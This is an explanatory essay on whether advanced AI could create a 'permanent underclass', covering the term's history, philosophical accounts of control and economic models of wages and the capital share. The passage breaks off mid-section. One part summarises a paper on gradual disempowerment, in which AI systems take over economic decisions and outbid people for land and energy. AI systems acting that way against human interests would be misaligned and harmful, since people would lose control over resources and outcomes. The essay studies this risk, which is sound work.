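# Could advanced AI permanently take away people's control over their economic and social lives?

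## The question and the economics behind it

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence able to do virtually all economically valuable work. Much of the debate about it is over whether such systems could kill everyone. Another debate is about whether most people, even if they survive and perhaps live in comfort, could permanently lose the ability to change their income, their position and the rules they live under.

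Most people who answer yes imagine that machines will do the work, the owners of the machines will collect the income, and everyone else will have nothing to sell that anyone needs to buy. People in Silicon Valley call this last group the "permanent underclass". Its members would live on transfers (benefits and other payments not earned by work) or on very low pay, with no way out for them or their descendants. The phrase is about sixty years old, and its history includes a failed forecast.

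### Where the phrase comes from

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s with his book *Challenge to Affluence*. In Swedish the word means the lower class. In *Desempleo y pobreza en los Estados Unidos*, the Spanish version of his chapter on the subject, Myrdal applied it to people who were out of work and gradually becoming unemployable while most Americans were doing better than ever.

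Myrdal's explanation centred on schooling. Half a century earlier, the spread of secondary education had closed the top of American business to self-made people without a diploma. That did limited harm, because they still had plenty of opportunities to rise at lower levels. But the same process then reached the middle positions and later the lower ones, until automation was making unskilled workers superfluous along with many skilled ones. The unskilled had no lower jobs to move into. Their children went to bad schools and started life as badly equipped as their parents, so in Myrdal's view the class line became practically a caste line. He also argued that the American poor had no political organisation and often did not vote, and that the parties forgot them after elections.

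Myrdal knew that the Great Depression had also produced masses of supposedly unemployable people, nearly all of whom found work once the war revived demand. He doubted that this would happen again, because employers now wanted educated workers. In its October 1963 review of the book, The New York Review of Books described the prospect that displaced workers would "remain permanently outside" the economy, but the reviewer found Myrdal's central point "asserted rather than forcefully demonstrated".

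Five months later Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and two dozen others sent President Johnson a memorandum on what they called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote that "a permanent impoverished and jobless class" was forming amid potential abundance. The committee also reported that a durable machine could cost as little as a third of one year's wages for the worker it replaced, and that private industry, through its own efforts, had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

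DeLong (2026), in *READING: Gunnar Myrdal*, an economist's newsletter on the book, notes that the following decade brought some of the strongest growth in modern American history and a sharp fall in unemployment, which made Myrdal's forecast look silly almost at once. The episode is a good reason to distrust predictions of permanent exclusion based on a few years of weak job figures. It is less relevant to transformative AI, because Myrdal's underclass was a minority without schooling, and he proposed to educate them. That could work only as long as employers needed educated people. If machines also do the educated work, schooling will no longer protect people from exclusion as Myrdal intended.

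By the 1980s, the word "underclass" was no longer tied to automation. It described how people behaved, and it carried a good deal of blame. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, an attack on the revived phrase, notes that in 1989 the policy scholar Isabel Sawhill listed the hallmarks of the underclass as violent crime, drug abuse, teen pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness.

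The automation sense came back in 2025 and 2026, in a much larger form. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), a New York Times essay based on interviews with AI workers, describes the theory that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour, after which everyone stays permanently in the class position they happen to occupy. Accounts of who started the theory differ. Moneywise, following a New Yorker report, traces the fear to an influential essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Scott Alexander's blog post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on Astral Codex Ten, credits essays by Laine, by Bear, and by Trammell and Dwarkesh.

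There is also a small dispute about the word's history. Sun writes that in the 1960s it described factory workers left behind by postwar automation, but City Journal doubts this. Automation is central to Myrdal's chapter, which supports Sun on the cause. But the people Myrdal had in mind also included sharecroppers, farm labourers and school leavers with no prospects.

### Who means it, who is joking, who rejects it

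Some of the people building AI take the idea seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Sun, he warned of an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or earn very low wages. It would begin with people of lower intellectual ability and grow as AI surpassed more of the population. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he was saying the shift had begun and nobody knew what to do about it.

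Forecasts that AI will do everyone's job are also good advertising for companies that sell AI, so these statements deserve some skepticism. But Sun's industry sources sounded more alarmed about jobs in private and became optimistic when she recorded them, which is hard to explain if the alarm is a sales pitch. Not all insiders think the outcome is inevitable. When Sun asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether he expected a permanent underclass, he called it "basically a societal choice".

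The most developed uses of the term "permanent underclass" do not require its members to be poor. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong forum post, disputes a scenario in which the underclass is rich by 2026 standards and the inequality is tolerable because the future is otherwise wonderful. The post argues that the wealthy end up in control in that scenario only because people can trade their claims on outer space for assets on Earth, and that no one has to design the claims that way. The two sides are arguing about permanence rather than poverty.

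People who use the phrase "permanent underclass" are often joking. Moneywise describes tech workers on six-figure salaries who talk about joining the underclass, partly as a joke and partly because they wonder whether their jobs will exist in a few years. *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, a post from the audience-research company Pulsar, found the phrase circulating on X in July 2026 well beyond the group that first used it. One user responded to news about Aschenbrenner's leveraged AI investments with "Welcome back to the permanent underclass".

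Alexander also finds this funny because the people spreading the meme are comfortable Californians who worry about being merely well-off while others become oligarchs. That is a fair description of who repeats the phrase, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. He thinks the forecast is unlikely because he expects AI to lead to either annihilation or plenty for all, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between them in which a few oligarchs capture everything.

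A City Journal article rejects the forecast. It argues that human wants have no limit, so people freed from one task by automation will move to another, as they always have. It warns instead that a generous "post-work" welfare state would pay people to stay out of work and so create the underclass it was meant to prevent. The premise about wants is plausible, but it establishes only that there will always be more to do. The rest of the argument depends on whether employers would still pay people to do it.

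In China, 格隆 (2026), in the column *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (roughly, "A terrifying idea is going round Silicon Valley"), asks why the elite assume that they will be spared. Their power rests on controlling information, sales channels and large organisations, and AI weakens all of these. The American homework-help company Chegg, for instance, has lost more than 99.5 percent of its peak market value. Chegg's fall is good evidence against the idea that today's rich are safe, but people who live on wages could still lose their livelihoods whichever set of owners came out on top.

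Sun reports that most economists do not expect the extreme scenario. Shaw (2026) takes a cautious middle position that is typical of the debate in *¿La IA podrá crear una 'clase baja permanente'?*, the Spanish edition of a Financial Times column. Shaw considers the San Francisco story guesswork without hard evidence, but thinks it may still point to some uncomfortable truths.

### Wages, capital and who gets the income

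Capital here means everything productive other than labour, land and natural resources, such as machines, chips, buildings and software. An AI model running in a data centre is capital, even if its output resembles a human worker's. This classification matters because when a firm replaces an accountant with a model, money that used to be paid for work becomes income for the owners of software and chips.

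The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. If a country earns 100 in a year and pays out 60 of it for work, its labour share is 60 percent. Shaw notes that economists tend to assume both shares stay constant in the long run. The San Francisco view is that AI will break this pattern. Such a change has some precedents. The American labour share fell around the turn of the century as technology-heavy "superstar" firms grew, according to Sun. Shaw cites a study of patents from the early 2000s in which workers received 30 cents of each dollar of value that a new invention added, and the other 70 cents became profit. Most of the workers' 30 cents went to employees who already earned high salaries.

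Full automation is the extreme case, in which production no longer needs human labour. It worries people because so much currently depends on wages, starting with income. The 1964 committee used the term "income-through-jobs link" to describe how a modern economy generally distributes the right to consume through jobs, leaving people without one dependent on whatever the government provides. Anyone who does not inherit must also save out of wages, and access to credit depends on them too, since a bank that grants a mortgage is lending against years of future pay. Someone with no wage therefore has trouble becoming an owner of capital.

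Paid work also gives people leverage, because they can withhold something that others need. Workers can strike or quit, so an employer who needs them has to take some notice. Amodei extends the point to politics, telling Axios that democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". A benefit payment can replace the income from a job but not the leverage, because its recipient has nothing to withhold.

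How far wages would fall depends largely on whether machines substitute for workers or complement them. Buses complement drivers, because a company that buys a second bus carries no more passengers until it finds a second driver. Cheap and plentiful buses therefore make drivers more valuable. Self-checkout tills substitute for cashiers, so each new till reduces a shop's need for them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far firms shift between capital and labour when their relative price changes. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent compared with the cost of machines. With an elasticity of 2, firms use about 2 percent more machinery per worker, which outweighs the higher wage, so labour's share of income falls. With an elasticity of one half, they use only about 0.5 percent more, and labour's share rises. Above the dividing line of 1, whichever factor grows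 faster gains income share, and that factor is capital if the stock of AI systems grows faster than the human workforce.

The split of income between labour and capital does not measure inequality between people, since everyone might own some capital. Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person receives everything. It equals the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income.

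DeLong puts South Africa's Gini coefficient at about 0.63, so the incomes of two randomly chosen South Africans differ, on average, by about 1.26 times the national mean. He uses the country to illustrate what Myrdal feared. A rich, productive core employs few people and pays them well, while unemployment stands above 30 percent. State redistribution lowers the Gini by more than 0.20, but the economy keeps recreating the inequality because the core has little use for most people's labour.

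Sun reports that AI models' win rate against human professionals on GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, had passed 80 percent by the spring of 2026, when only months earlier no model had matched the experts. According to 格隆, by December 2026 about a dozen engineers using AI could reproduce the core functions of organisations that had employed thousands or tens of thousands of people.

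The effect on jobs is less clear. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) reports that Stanford economists, using payroll data, found a 16 percent drop, within little more than a year, in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August, Shaw still judged the labour-market evidence limited and inconclusive. A drop of that size is serious for the people affected, but it is also compatible with a difficult few years of adjustment, after which most people go on earning a living.

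### The chain of claims

The prediction of a permanent underclass bundles together four claims, and they need separate tests.

1. **Labour loses its value.** AI and robots do nearly all work so cheaply that most people cannot earn a living by selling their labour.
2. **Wealth positions freeze.** Without wages to save from, people who own little have no way to become owners, and those who own a lot stay ahead, as do their heirs.
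3. **Political weight goes.** Governments and owners no longer need most people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and stop having to listen to them.
4. **The result lasts.** Nothing later on, whether revolt, reform, competition or plain accident, reopens the way up.

The full prediction requires all four claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had come true, would have to give the full prediction only about 24 percent. Some of the claims can also turn out false while others hold. If the public owned a large part of the machines, wages could vanish without leaving most people poor or stuck. And if voters kept real power after losing their jobs, they could later vote to give themselves that ownership.

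## What control over one's circumstances consists of

Control over one's circumstances is a person's ability to change their income, their position and the rules they live under, by acting alone or with others. Acting with others counts because hardly anyone can change a law or a pay scale alone. A nurse in a democracy can retrain, move to another hospital, strike with her colleagues and vote. These options give her a fair amount of control, even if she never uses them and never becomes rich.

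### Income, equality, happiness and jobs

People can have a decent income and almost no control over their circumstances. *Development as Freedom* (Sen 2000) recounts a finding by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slaves in the American South consumed about as much as free farm labourers and lived about as long as people in France and Holland. Yet slaves ran away, and after abolition the freed workers generally refused when planters offered them more than double their old incomes to go on working in gangs. Gang labour was harsh, so some may have refused because of the work itself rather than because of who was in charge of it. *Slavery, Freedom, and Sen* (Engerman 2003) returns to the example and concludes that good things do not necessarily go together, since a bad institution can produce outcomes that look favourable.

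Control is also different from equality. If a ruler pays everyone the same allowance but can cancel it at any time, incomes are equal but only the ruler has control. People with unequal wealth can also have similar control. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, points out that everyone in a country may have the same secure right to travel, while only some can afford a chauffeur or a private plane. Still, he thinks a lot of redistribution is probably necessary before people can deal with each other as equals.

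Happiness is a poor guide to how much control people have, because people adapt to their circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* notes that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope. Pettit, borrowing from Isaiah Berlin, argues that if freedom meant getting what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

Having a job is the easiest of the four to confuse with control, since most people now get much of their control through work. But slaves had work, and someone with control over their life may live on a large portfolio of shares and have no job. Sen argues that unemployment also damages people's skills, health and self-confidence, which a benefit payment doesn't repair. He was writing about Europe when 10 to 12 percent of workers in many of its big economies were unemployed. Some of that damage presumably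 comes from being jobless while everyone else works, and it might be milder if nobody had a job, but the loss of bargaining power would be no milder.

### The six parts

Earning power, or what others would pay for a person's work, is different from the ability to withhold that work. Planters badly needed slaves' labour, but slaves could not refuse to work, so being valuable gave them little leverage. Leverage also weakens when a substitute is available. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could displace people from the economy, culture and government step by step, predicts that unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI workers instead, and that boycotts would weaken because human consumers would do a smaller share of the spending.

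Ownership provides an income that does not depend on an employer. It also provides leverage, because an owner can refuse to sell, lend or invest. Both depend on courts that protect property. The chance of rising is the likelihood that effort, talent or saving will move a person, or their children, to a better position. A poor student may have a good chance of rising and a comfortable retired person almost none.

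Political voice, which includes voting, protesting and organising, is the part of this control that lets people influence the rules themselves. Exit is the ability to leave for another employer or another country. In parts of rural India, debt has tied farm workers to a single employer, and Sen counts their move to free contracts as a gain in freedom whether or not it raises output. But exit requires somewhere to go. Quitting doesn't get a worker a better job if no other employer wants them, and a country that selects immigrants for skills or money has little reason to admit someone with neither.

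To some extent, one part of this control can make up for the lack of another. Savings help workers endure a strike, and voters can give themselves pensions. Full automation would directly remove people's earning power and their ability to withhold work. It is harder to say how much else they would lose as a result, and most of the disagreement about a permanent underclass is about this.

### Why it might matter to people who live well

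Pettit makes the most direct argument that comfortable people can still lack something important. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a kind one. Berlin had compared freedom to having open doors, including doors you don't intend to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. An employee whose boss can fire her at will lacks this freedom, even if the boss is generous and never fires anyone.

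Pettit (2001) argues in *Capability and Freedom* that you are free to choose between A and B only if your preference decides which you get. This must hold whichever option you prefer, or a prisoner who is content in his cell would count as free. It must also hold without depending on anyone's favour. Otherwise a servant could become free by learning to flatter his master, which is no more plausible than the prisoner becoming free by learning to like his cell. As a practical test, Pettit asks whether people can look each other in the eye without the other's power giving them reason for fear or deference.

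Critics have objected since the eighteenth century that this just means people want to be secure against interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* reports Pettit's reply that an exceptionally benevolent master may provide that security but is still a master. If security is all that matters, it is enough to make the master more benevolent, whereas Pettit wants to reduce the master's power over others.

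People can have this kind of control without actively running their own lives. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of holding an "athletic" ideal in which only what people achieve through their own effort counts. Pettit replies that a person's preferences can govern what happens even when others do all the work, as when doctors follow the known wishes of an unconscious patient. Someone who never works could therefore have plenty of control, as long as the people who support them have to respond to what they want.

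Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion by starting from equality. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), a reply to her work, describes the view she opposes, that justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did nothing to bring on themselves. An equal allowance from an all-powerful owner might meet that standard rather well. In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Anderson instead describes inequality as a matter of relations between people. Some give orders that others can't challenge (power), some receive esteem while others receive contempt (status), and some have their interests considered by decision-makers while others are ignored (standing). Someone can have one of these advantages without the others. Women who married into wealth under the old law of coverture enjoyed more esteem than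 workers did, but were powerless against their husbands. An underclass could be rich and still be powerless in much the same way.

Sen's own measure is capability, which is what a person is actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy, moving around or taking part in public life. It includes how people get things as well as what they get. He imagines a dictator who assigns everyone exactly the job, income and goods they would have chosen in a free market, and he thinks people would still have good reason to prefer choosing for themselves. He also holds that people without political rights lack important freedoms even when they are economically secure, because they have no part in decisions about public affairs.

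### If welfare is all that counts

Many people will find this too fussy. Cohen held that a person has access to whatever he actually has, "no matter how he came to have it". Pettit expects critics such as Richard Arneson to add that health, food and shelter are what fundamentally matter, and that the power to refuse them is a luxury if providing that power leaves people worse off overall. Abundance seems to strengthen their case, because people strike, bargain and vote largely to get things. If machines made nearly everything cheap, people would have little need for leverage. The scenario in which the underclass is rich by 2026 standards relies on roughly this reasoning.

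Some of this is right. Pettit accepts that flattering a ruler may be better than starving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats non-domination as one good among several, and gives the example of a community whose fair, publicly known rules regulate life in minute detail. Most people would hate living there, even though nobody is at anyone else's mercy.

But even someone who cares only about welfare should care how long the abundance will last. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the provider withdraws it, the chance that it lasts through a seventy-year life is only about one half. Control is worth having as insurance because it lets people resist a withdrawal or find another source. Abundance makes control unimportant only if the supply is almost certain to continue. Even then, dependence may be bad in itself. Pettit's example of the servant seems persuasive here, since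 most people would not want to spend their lives staying on someone's good side, but it doesn't show how much comfort they should give up to avoid doing so.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In relative disempowerment, one of two degrees they distinguish, people keep their wealth or gain more, perhaps from shares or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. The economy appears to thrive, but more and more of it serves purposes that have nothing to do with people. For culture, the paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever although their cultures are marginal within the states around them.

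In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could still be cheap.

The milder condition could turn into the severe one even as people spend more. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100 percent to 1 percent. People would then spend ten times as much as before. But the supply of land is fixed, so if every buyer spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people would end up with only 1 percent of it. They might have much better medicine but too little land to grow the food they need.

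The paper is mainly about how much influence humanity has compared with AI systems, whereas the concern about an underclass is how much influence most people have compared with a few owners. If a few hundred people owned and controlled all the AI systems, humans would still direct the economy, but most people would have lost control over their own circumstances.

### Four hard cases

The cases below are a pensioner who can vote, a rentier (someone who lives on income from property) who cannot vote, a citizen of a generous oil monarchy, and a person ten times richer than they are today whose income someone else can stop at will.

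| Part of control | Pensioner with a vote | Rentier without a vote | Citizen of a generous oil monarchy | Tenfold income, stoppable at will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning power | Little | Little need of it | Varies | None |
| Withholding work | No | No, but can withhold capital | Weak | No |
| Ownership | Perhaps a home and savings | Yes | Only as secure as the ruler allows | Only savings the payer can't reach |
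| Chance of rising | Small | Good, by reinvesting | Mostly through favour | Only by saving |
| Political voice | Yes | No | No | None over the payer |
| Exit | Limited | Strong if the wealth can move | Possible, but the benefits stay behind | No other payer |

A pensioner depends on the state for an income and has no labour to withhold from an employer, yet does not live at anyone's mercy. Pettit's explanation is that a government that cuts pensions has to fear the voters' reaction, campaigners act on behalf of pensioners who take no part themselves, and politicians may have to live under the pension rules they write. People can therefore have control over their circumstances without working, as long as governments still have reason to fear voters who don't work.

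The rentier has more money and more ways to use it, but no say over the rules that protect it. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that England's power to take one penny from the American colonists was also a power to take "the last penny they have". Pettit made a similar point in the online magazine Persuasion, noting that Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed the colonies, while declaring that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. A rentier can guard against this threat by moving money abroad, unless all of their wealth is in land.

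Pettit illustrates the oil monarchy with a potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He hires excellent teachers, subsidises public helicopters and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. Pettit concludes that the subjects have good prospects but lack capability, because nothing obliges the potentate to continue. Their position is worse if they can secure the benefits by fawning on his family. Citizens of a real monarchy who also have careers, businesses and passports have more control than Pettit's subjects, though still none over the ruler.

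The person with ten times today's income looks the weakest of the four, and making the payment unconditional would help only partly. A basic income stops officials from choosing who receives it, which is why some of Pettit's allies favour it, but whoever funds it can still end it for everyone. Being able to save would make the recipient much less dependent on the payer. Someone who lives on a tenth of the income and invests the rest at a 3 percent return would need less than four years to build a fund that pays today's income indefinitely. After that, a threat to stop the payments would have much less force. But if the money comes as credits that expire, or the payer can empty the account, the recipient would remain just as dependent however long they tried to save.

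## Whether human labour would lose its value

Machines have been taking over human work for about two centuries, and wages have risen enormously in that time. Anyone who expects AI to make labour worthless has to explain what would be different now. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, offers an explanation that other economists have replied to.

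### The substitution argument

Their argument has three steps.

1. So far, capital and labour have been complements. More machines made workers more valuable, so wages rose as capital accumulated.
2. Advanced enough AI and robotics will make capital a substitute for labour.
3. Owners can then keep adding capital without running short of people to operate it, and the capital share tends towards 100 percent.

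The title refers to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a war or some other shock resets it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. As long as machines need workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so returns fall and wages rise. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another well gets richer, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than they did at the start.

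Piketty's account of the past requires that firms could easily replace labour with capital all along, meaning an elasticity of substitution above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very consistently that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Studies of single firms and industries have found the same. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares, the opposite of what easy substitution would produce.

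They add two indirect arguments that labour has been the bottleneck. The first is that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that can each do one worker's job, making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so inventors would have concentrated on capital if labour had not been the bottleneck. The second is that the leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries. If capital could expand production by itself, better technology would have kept raising the growth rate.

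Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce relative to output, yet its share of income fell. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reversed once he adjusted for depreciation and prices and left out housing.

This is a convincing case about the past, but nearly all the evidence concerns machines that needed people to run them. Whether AI will need people depends on the technology, and the old estimates can't settle that. Trammell and Patel accept that if some important work can still be done only by people, demand for labour will soar and the labour share could even rise. But their argument doesn't require every job to disappear. It requires only that each job have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't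 shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. They add that rising wages would make automating the remaining work increasingly profitable.

### A falling share and a falling wage

Economists often study this question with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which relates output Y to capital K and labour L:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

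Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of capital. If capital and labour each earn what they add to output, the capital share is:

aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)

Suppose there is one unit each of capital and labour and a is 0.4, so the capital share is 40 percent. Capital per worker then rises to 100 times its original level, with no change in technology. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10, so the capital share rises to 4/4.6, or 87 percent. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and K^ρ is 0.01, so the share drops to 0.004/0.604, or about 0.7 percent. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a L^(1−a), in which the shares never change.

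| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 0.0003 times |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 0.06 times |
| 2 | 87% | 21 times | 4.6 times | 0.46 times |

If capital grows 100-fold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, capital becomes so abundant relative to labour that its owners earn less than 3 percent of their former income. With an elasticity of 2, the same growth reduces labour's share of income from 60 to 13 percent, but the wage still rises 4.6-fold because output grows so much. If capital grew 10,000-fold at that elasticity, labour's share would fall to 1.5 percent and the wage would be about 41 times as high.

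A collapse in labour's share of income is therefore different from a collapse in wages. Trammell and Patel argue only that the share would collapse, and they note that under full automation "absolute wages may even be very high". The difference matters a great deal for an underclass. Its members could save and buy assets if their wages quadrupled, even if the owners of capital became far richer than them, but not if their wages didn't cover food and rent.

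### When wages themselves fall

In the CES function above, adding capital cannot lower the wage. Even if machines were perfect substitutes for people, an extra machine would not change each worker's output. Wages fall only if something else also changes, such as the amount of land or equipment per worker, human or artificial.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. He counts AI systems as additional labour and reserves the word "capital" for things like factories and railways. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with output Y = A·L^a·K^b, where A is the level of technology, the wage is what one more worker adds:

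wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 while the stock of factories and railways stays the same, the wage falls to 16 percent of its old level. The wage would recover fully if that stock also grew 100-fold.

Land can't be multiplied this way. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. Multiplying labour and capital by 100 would leave the wage at 63 percent of its old level, and productivity would have to rise 58 percent to make up the loss. Barnett thinks innovation could outpace scarcity for many years. But it can't forever, since productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years.

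In the past, starvation put a floor under wages, because a workforce that couldn't feed itself shrank until pay recovered. Barnett points out that AI workers would remove this floor. Their minimum cost is the energy they run on, which could be less than a person needs to stay alive. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Even then, he expects that dividends, welfare or charity could keep people comfortable.

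Barnett's long-run argument is hard to dispute if the economy runs into physical limits. The 20-year odds are more doubtful. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 percent. With a matching land exponent of 0.05, the hundredfold expansion would cut wages by only about 21 percent, which modest technical progress could offset. The loss would be larger if land and energy became harder to replace as they grew scarcer, because their share of income would then rise.

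Wages can also collapse without a shortage of land. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. At first automation raises wages, because machines take the easy tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which are in greater demand than before. But as automation continues, workers crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually there are more workers than are needed for the tasks only people can do, and some have to compete with machines. From then on, a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital.

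The more capital there is, the later this happens. With equal amounts of capital and labour, it happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens when they can do 91 percent. In one of the paper's examples with ten times as much capital, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. Labour can therefore lose most of its value while a good deal of work still requires people.

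Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
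| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, followed by a long tail of difficult tasks | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

With the paper's parameter values, a collapse in wages means a fall from about 1.4 units at the start to 0.5, or roughly 64 percent. Output meanwhile settles into growth of 18 percent a year in the baseline AGI scenario. In one of the paper's more hopeful extensions, AI also automates research, and better technology eventually raises everyone's income, including wages. But if a scarce natural resource takes 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

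### Two arguments that workers would gain

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They prove that new technology raises the average wage as long as investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. At least one group of workers must gain in any case, and every group gains if people can move freely between occupations. A post on the economics blog Digitopoly, *an old result on automation and wages* (2019), traces the central result to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon.

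Simon's version can be shown with simple arithmetic. Suppose that making one unit of a good takes half an hour of labour and uses up half a unit of capital. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the capital costs 0.55. Competition drives the price down to cost, so if the good sells for 1, the remaining 0.45 pays for half an hour's work, or 0.90 an hour. Now suppose a new technique needs only a quarter of an hour of labour but 0.6 units of capital. The capital costs 0.66, and the remaining 0.34 pays a wage of 1.36 an hour. Wages rise even though the technique saves labour, because competition passes the savings on and capital receives only its usual return.

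The result depends on capital earning that usual return. If the rush to build machines pushed the interest rate to 40 percent, the capital would cost 0.84 and the wage would fall to 0.64. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why new technology would raise interest rates. But in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the return on capital roughly triples, which helps explain why wages collapse in those scenarios. The economist Ben Moll commented under the Digitopoly post that he and two co-authors had overturned the result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to its return.

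Caselli and Manning also name two exceptions. The gains could go to the owners of some scarce resource that robots need, such as a rare earth. And if robots became identical to people or better, labour would no longer be in limited supply, and wages would fall to zero along with all prices. Their proof is a good answer to the fear that ordinary automation makes workers poorer, but it does not cover full automation.

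Restrepo (2025) considers full automation in *We Won't Be Missed*, a chapter on work after AGI. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "accessory" work, which doesn't have to. Energy, logistics and science are likely bottlenecks, while fine dining and live performance may be accessory. As computing power grows, machines take on all the bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them. Some accessory work may stay entirely human because automating it would waste computing power. No wage can then exceed the cost of having a computer do the same work. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income goes to zero.

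Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before. If their move raised total output, the AI economy would have been using them badly, which competition rules out. They must therefore earn at least as much in the AI economy as they could in the zone.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, but the two models use different baselines. Restrepo compares the end state with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. Workers today earn far more than that because machines complement them, and they stand to lose this premium. Restrepo adds that his proof fails if AI uses up some finite resource that people also need. For example, a zone without AI would offer people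 little protection if data centres had bought the land and electricity.

His title refers to a loss that good wages wouldn't make up for. Once machines can do all the essential work, half the population could stop working and, he writes, "no one would notice". Workers might then be well paid and still have no leverage, because a strike would hardly affect anyone.

### Objections to the vanishing labour share

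Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could raise the capital share but thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that it would reach 100 percent. He distinguishes three scenarios. In the historical one, capital and labour are complements and the capital share stays around 30 to 40 percent. In the middle one, it becomes easy to substitute capital for labour, and the capital share climbs to 50, 60 or 70 percent, then levels off. Labour's share goes to zero only in the extreme scenario, where capital grows without limit.

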